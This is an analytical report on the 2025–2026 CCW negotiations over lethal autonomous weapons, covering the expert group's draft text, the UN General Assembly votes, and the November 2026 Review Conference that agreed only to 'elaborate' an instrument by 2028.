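A full day of UN meetings is usually two three-hour sessions. If half of the CCW's 128 parties each spoke for five minutes on one disputed paragraph, they would need five hours and twenty minutes, or most of a day. At that rate, delegations could go through about ten difficult paragraphs once in ten days. Twenty days would have allowed a second reading, which is usually when compromises appear, because delegations have had time to consult their governments.

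A short session also makes delay more effective. When the group meets for ten days a year, a delegation that spends a morning on procedure uses up a twentieth of the year's meeting time. But the shortage of time does not explain very much, because the group also met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 and agreed on a text in 2026.

### The draft text and the last session

In den Bosch gathered the elements in a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. The group's December 2025 version opens with the condition that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. This makes compromise safer, because a government that gives way on one paragraph can withdraw its consent if it gets nothing in return on another. It also meant every paragraph was still open when the final session began.

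The text attracted support quickly. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations", according to Noor. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them CCW parties, and after the final session Human Rights Watch counted 76. The CCW parties as a group showed less urgency. At their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, they skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

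Some delegations already thought the draft was losing content. In consultations early in 2026, participants complained that it no longer contained language the group had agreed earlier on predictability, traceability and reliability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* adds that the chair was urging delegations not to raise new ideas, because the mandate was about to expire.

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, delegations received the draft final report on the same morning that in den Bosch presented his plan for reading it. They adopted a version by consensus that Friday.

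日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) gives the fullest description of the adopted text. The small Japanese news outlet worked from the UN documents. The group's characterisation excludes any weapon for which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time. A cruise missile set to hit a particular bridge at noon is therefore not a LAWS. A munition that circles over a valley looking for radars probably is one, since nobody has chosen which radar it will hit or when.

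The report also lists measures for complying with humanitarian law. States should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on target types, area and duration. Where feasible, they should be able to switch a weapon off. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. Much of this resembles the American-led draft articles of 2023, which may help explain why the United States could accept it.

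According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said that a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. The ICRC added that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the substance of any prohibitions or restrictions. The complaint about predictability in early 2026 therefore turned out to be justified.

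Human Rights Watch thought the report failed to reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Both judgments seem fair. After avoiding the question for years, the group had agreed which weapons it was talking about, but it had not agreed to give up any that existing law allowed.

### What the General Assembly's votes can do

While the Geneva group worked by consensus, supporters of a treaty were winning votes in New York. Resolutions on disarmament go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member has a vote, and then to the full Assembly.

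The committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed it that December by 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia voted against it and the United States in favour. The Arms Control Association reported that a year later the Assembly authorised only two days of consultations on the subject.

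The United States opposed a binding treaty throughout, but in 2023 it supported a resolution that only asked for discussion. In 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Noor records that 156 states voted for the 2025 resolution in the First Committee, five voted against, including Russia and the United States, and eight abstained.

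The resolution of October 2026 went further and called on the CCW parties to start negotiating. 日本時事新聞 reported that the committee voted 163 to 5 in favour, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. Thirty of the UN's 193 members did not vote in favour, so even if all 30 belonged to the CCW, more than 90 other CCW parties must have voted for the resolution.

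A majority in the Assembly can commission a report, pay for consultations, show which governments are in the minority, and convene a conference to write a treaty. The Assembly convened one on nuclear weapons in 2016, and 122 states adopted a ban the next year, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. An Assembly majority cannot compel the CCW parties to act, because they follow their own rules. In October 2026, a large majority of the CCW parties supported a request that the parties open negotiations, but when they met in Geneva three weeks later under the consensus rule, they did not agree to open them.

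### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegations met informally to get around its veto, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they never formally reviewed how the treaty was working, which is the purpose of a Review Conference.

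The main proposals differed on what the group should produce, its deadline and its meeting time. The table compares them with the decision, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
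| Compromise proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The seven states replied, in effect, that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements and that another round of discussion would only repeat the last one.

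In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed over the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so some of the account is second-hand. By Friday afternoon, the text on the screen proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions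 was gone.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules along with Russia, Stanciuc writes. France wanted a "hybrid document", and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing. The resistance beyond Russia fits the suspicion that Russia's objections in 2022 had spared other governments from having to object.

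The size of the majority for a treaty is unclear because the published counts measure different things. In September, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 states behind the broader position of supporting a binding instrument. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put support for binding rules within a short time at around 100 states. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites the campaign's worldwide count of 130, which is more states than the CCW has parties. Each count except the 76 equals roughly three-quarters or more of the number of CCW parties, though the counts may include states that are not parties.

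The decision requires the group to draw up an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Stanciuc, following Politico, writes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. This is misleading because the group must recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

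Reactions varied. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Secretary-General had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, but they did not.

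Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This looks right for Russia, but the United States had asked for an explicitly non-binding text and a five-year mandate, and it got neither. The new mandate is also stronger than the 2023 one, because the group must now write the instrument itself and not just its elements.

The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But unlike the expert group's members, the committee's members knew from the start that they were writing a convention, and they could vote if they failed to reach consensus.

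The group next meets on 1–5 March 2027, and then from 30 August to 3 September. Its report is due at the parties' 2028 meeting. A binding protocol would need consensus first in the group to recommend it, and then among the parties to adopt it.
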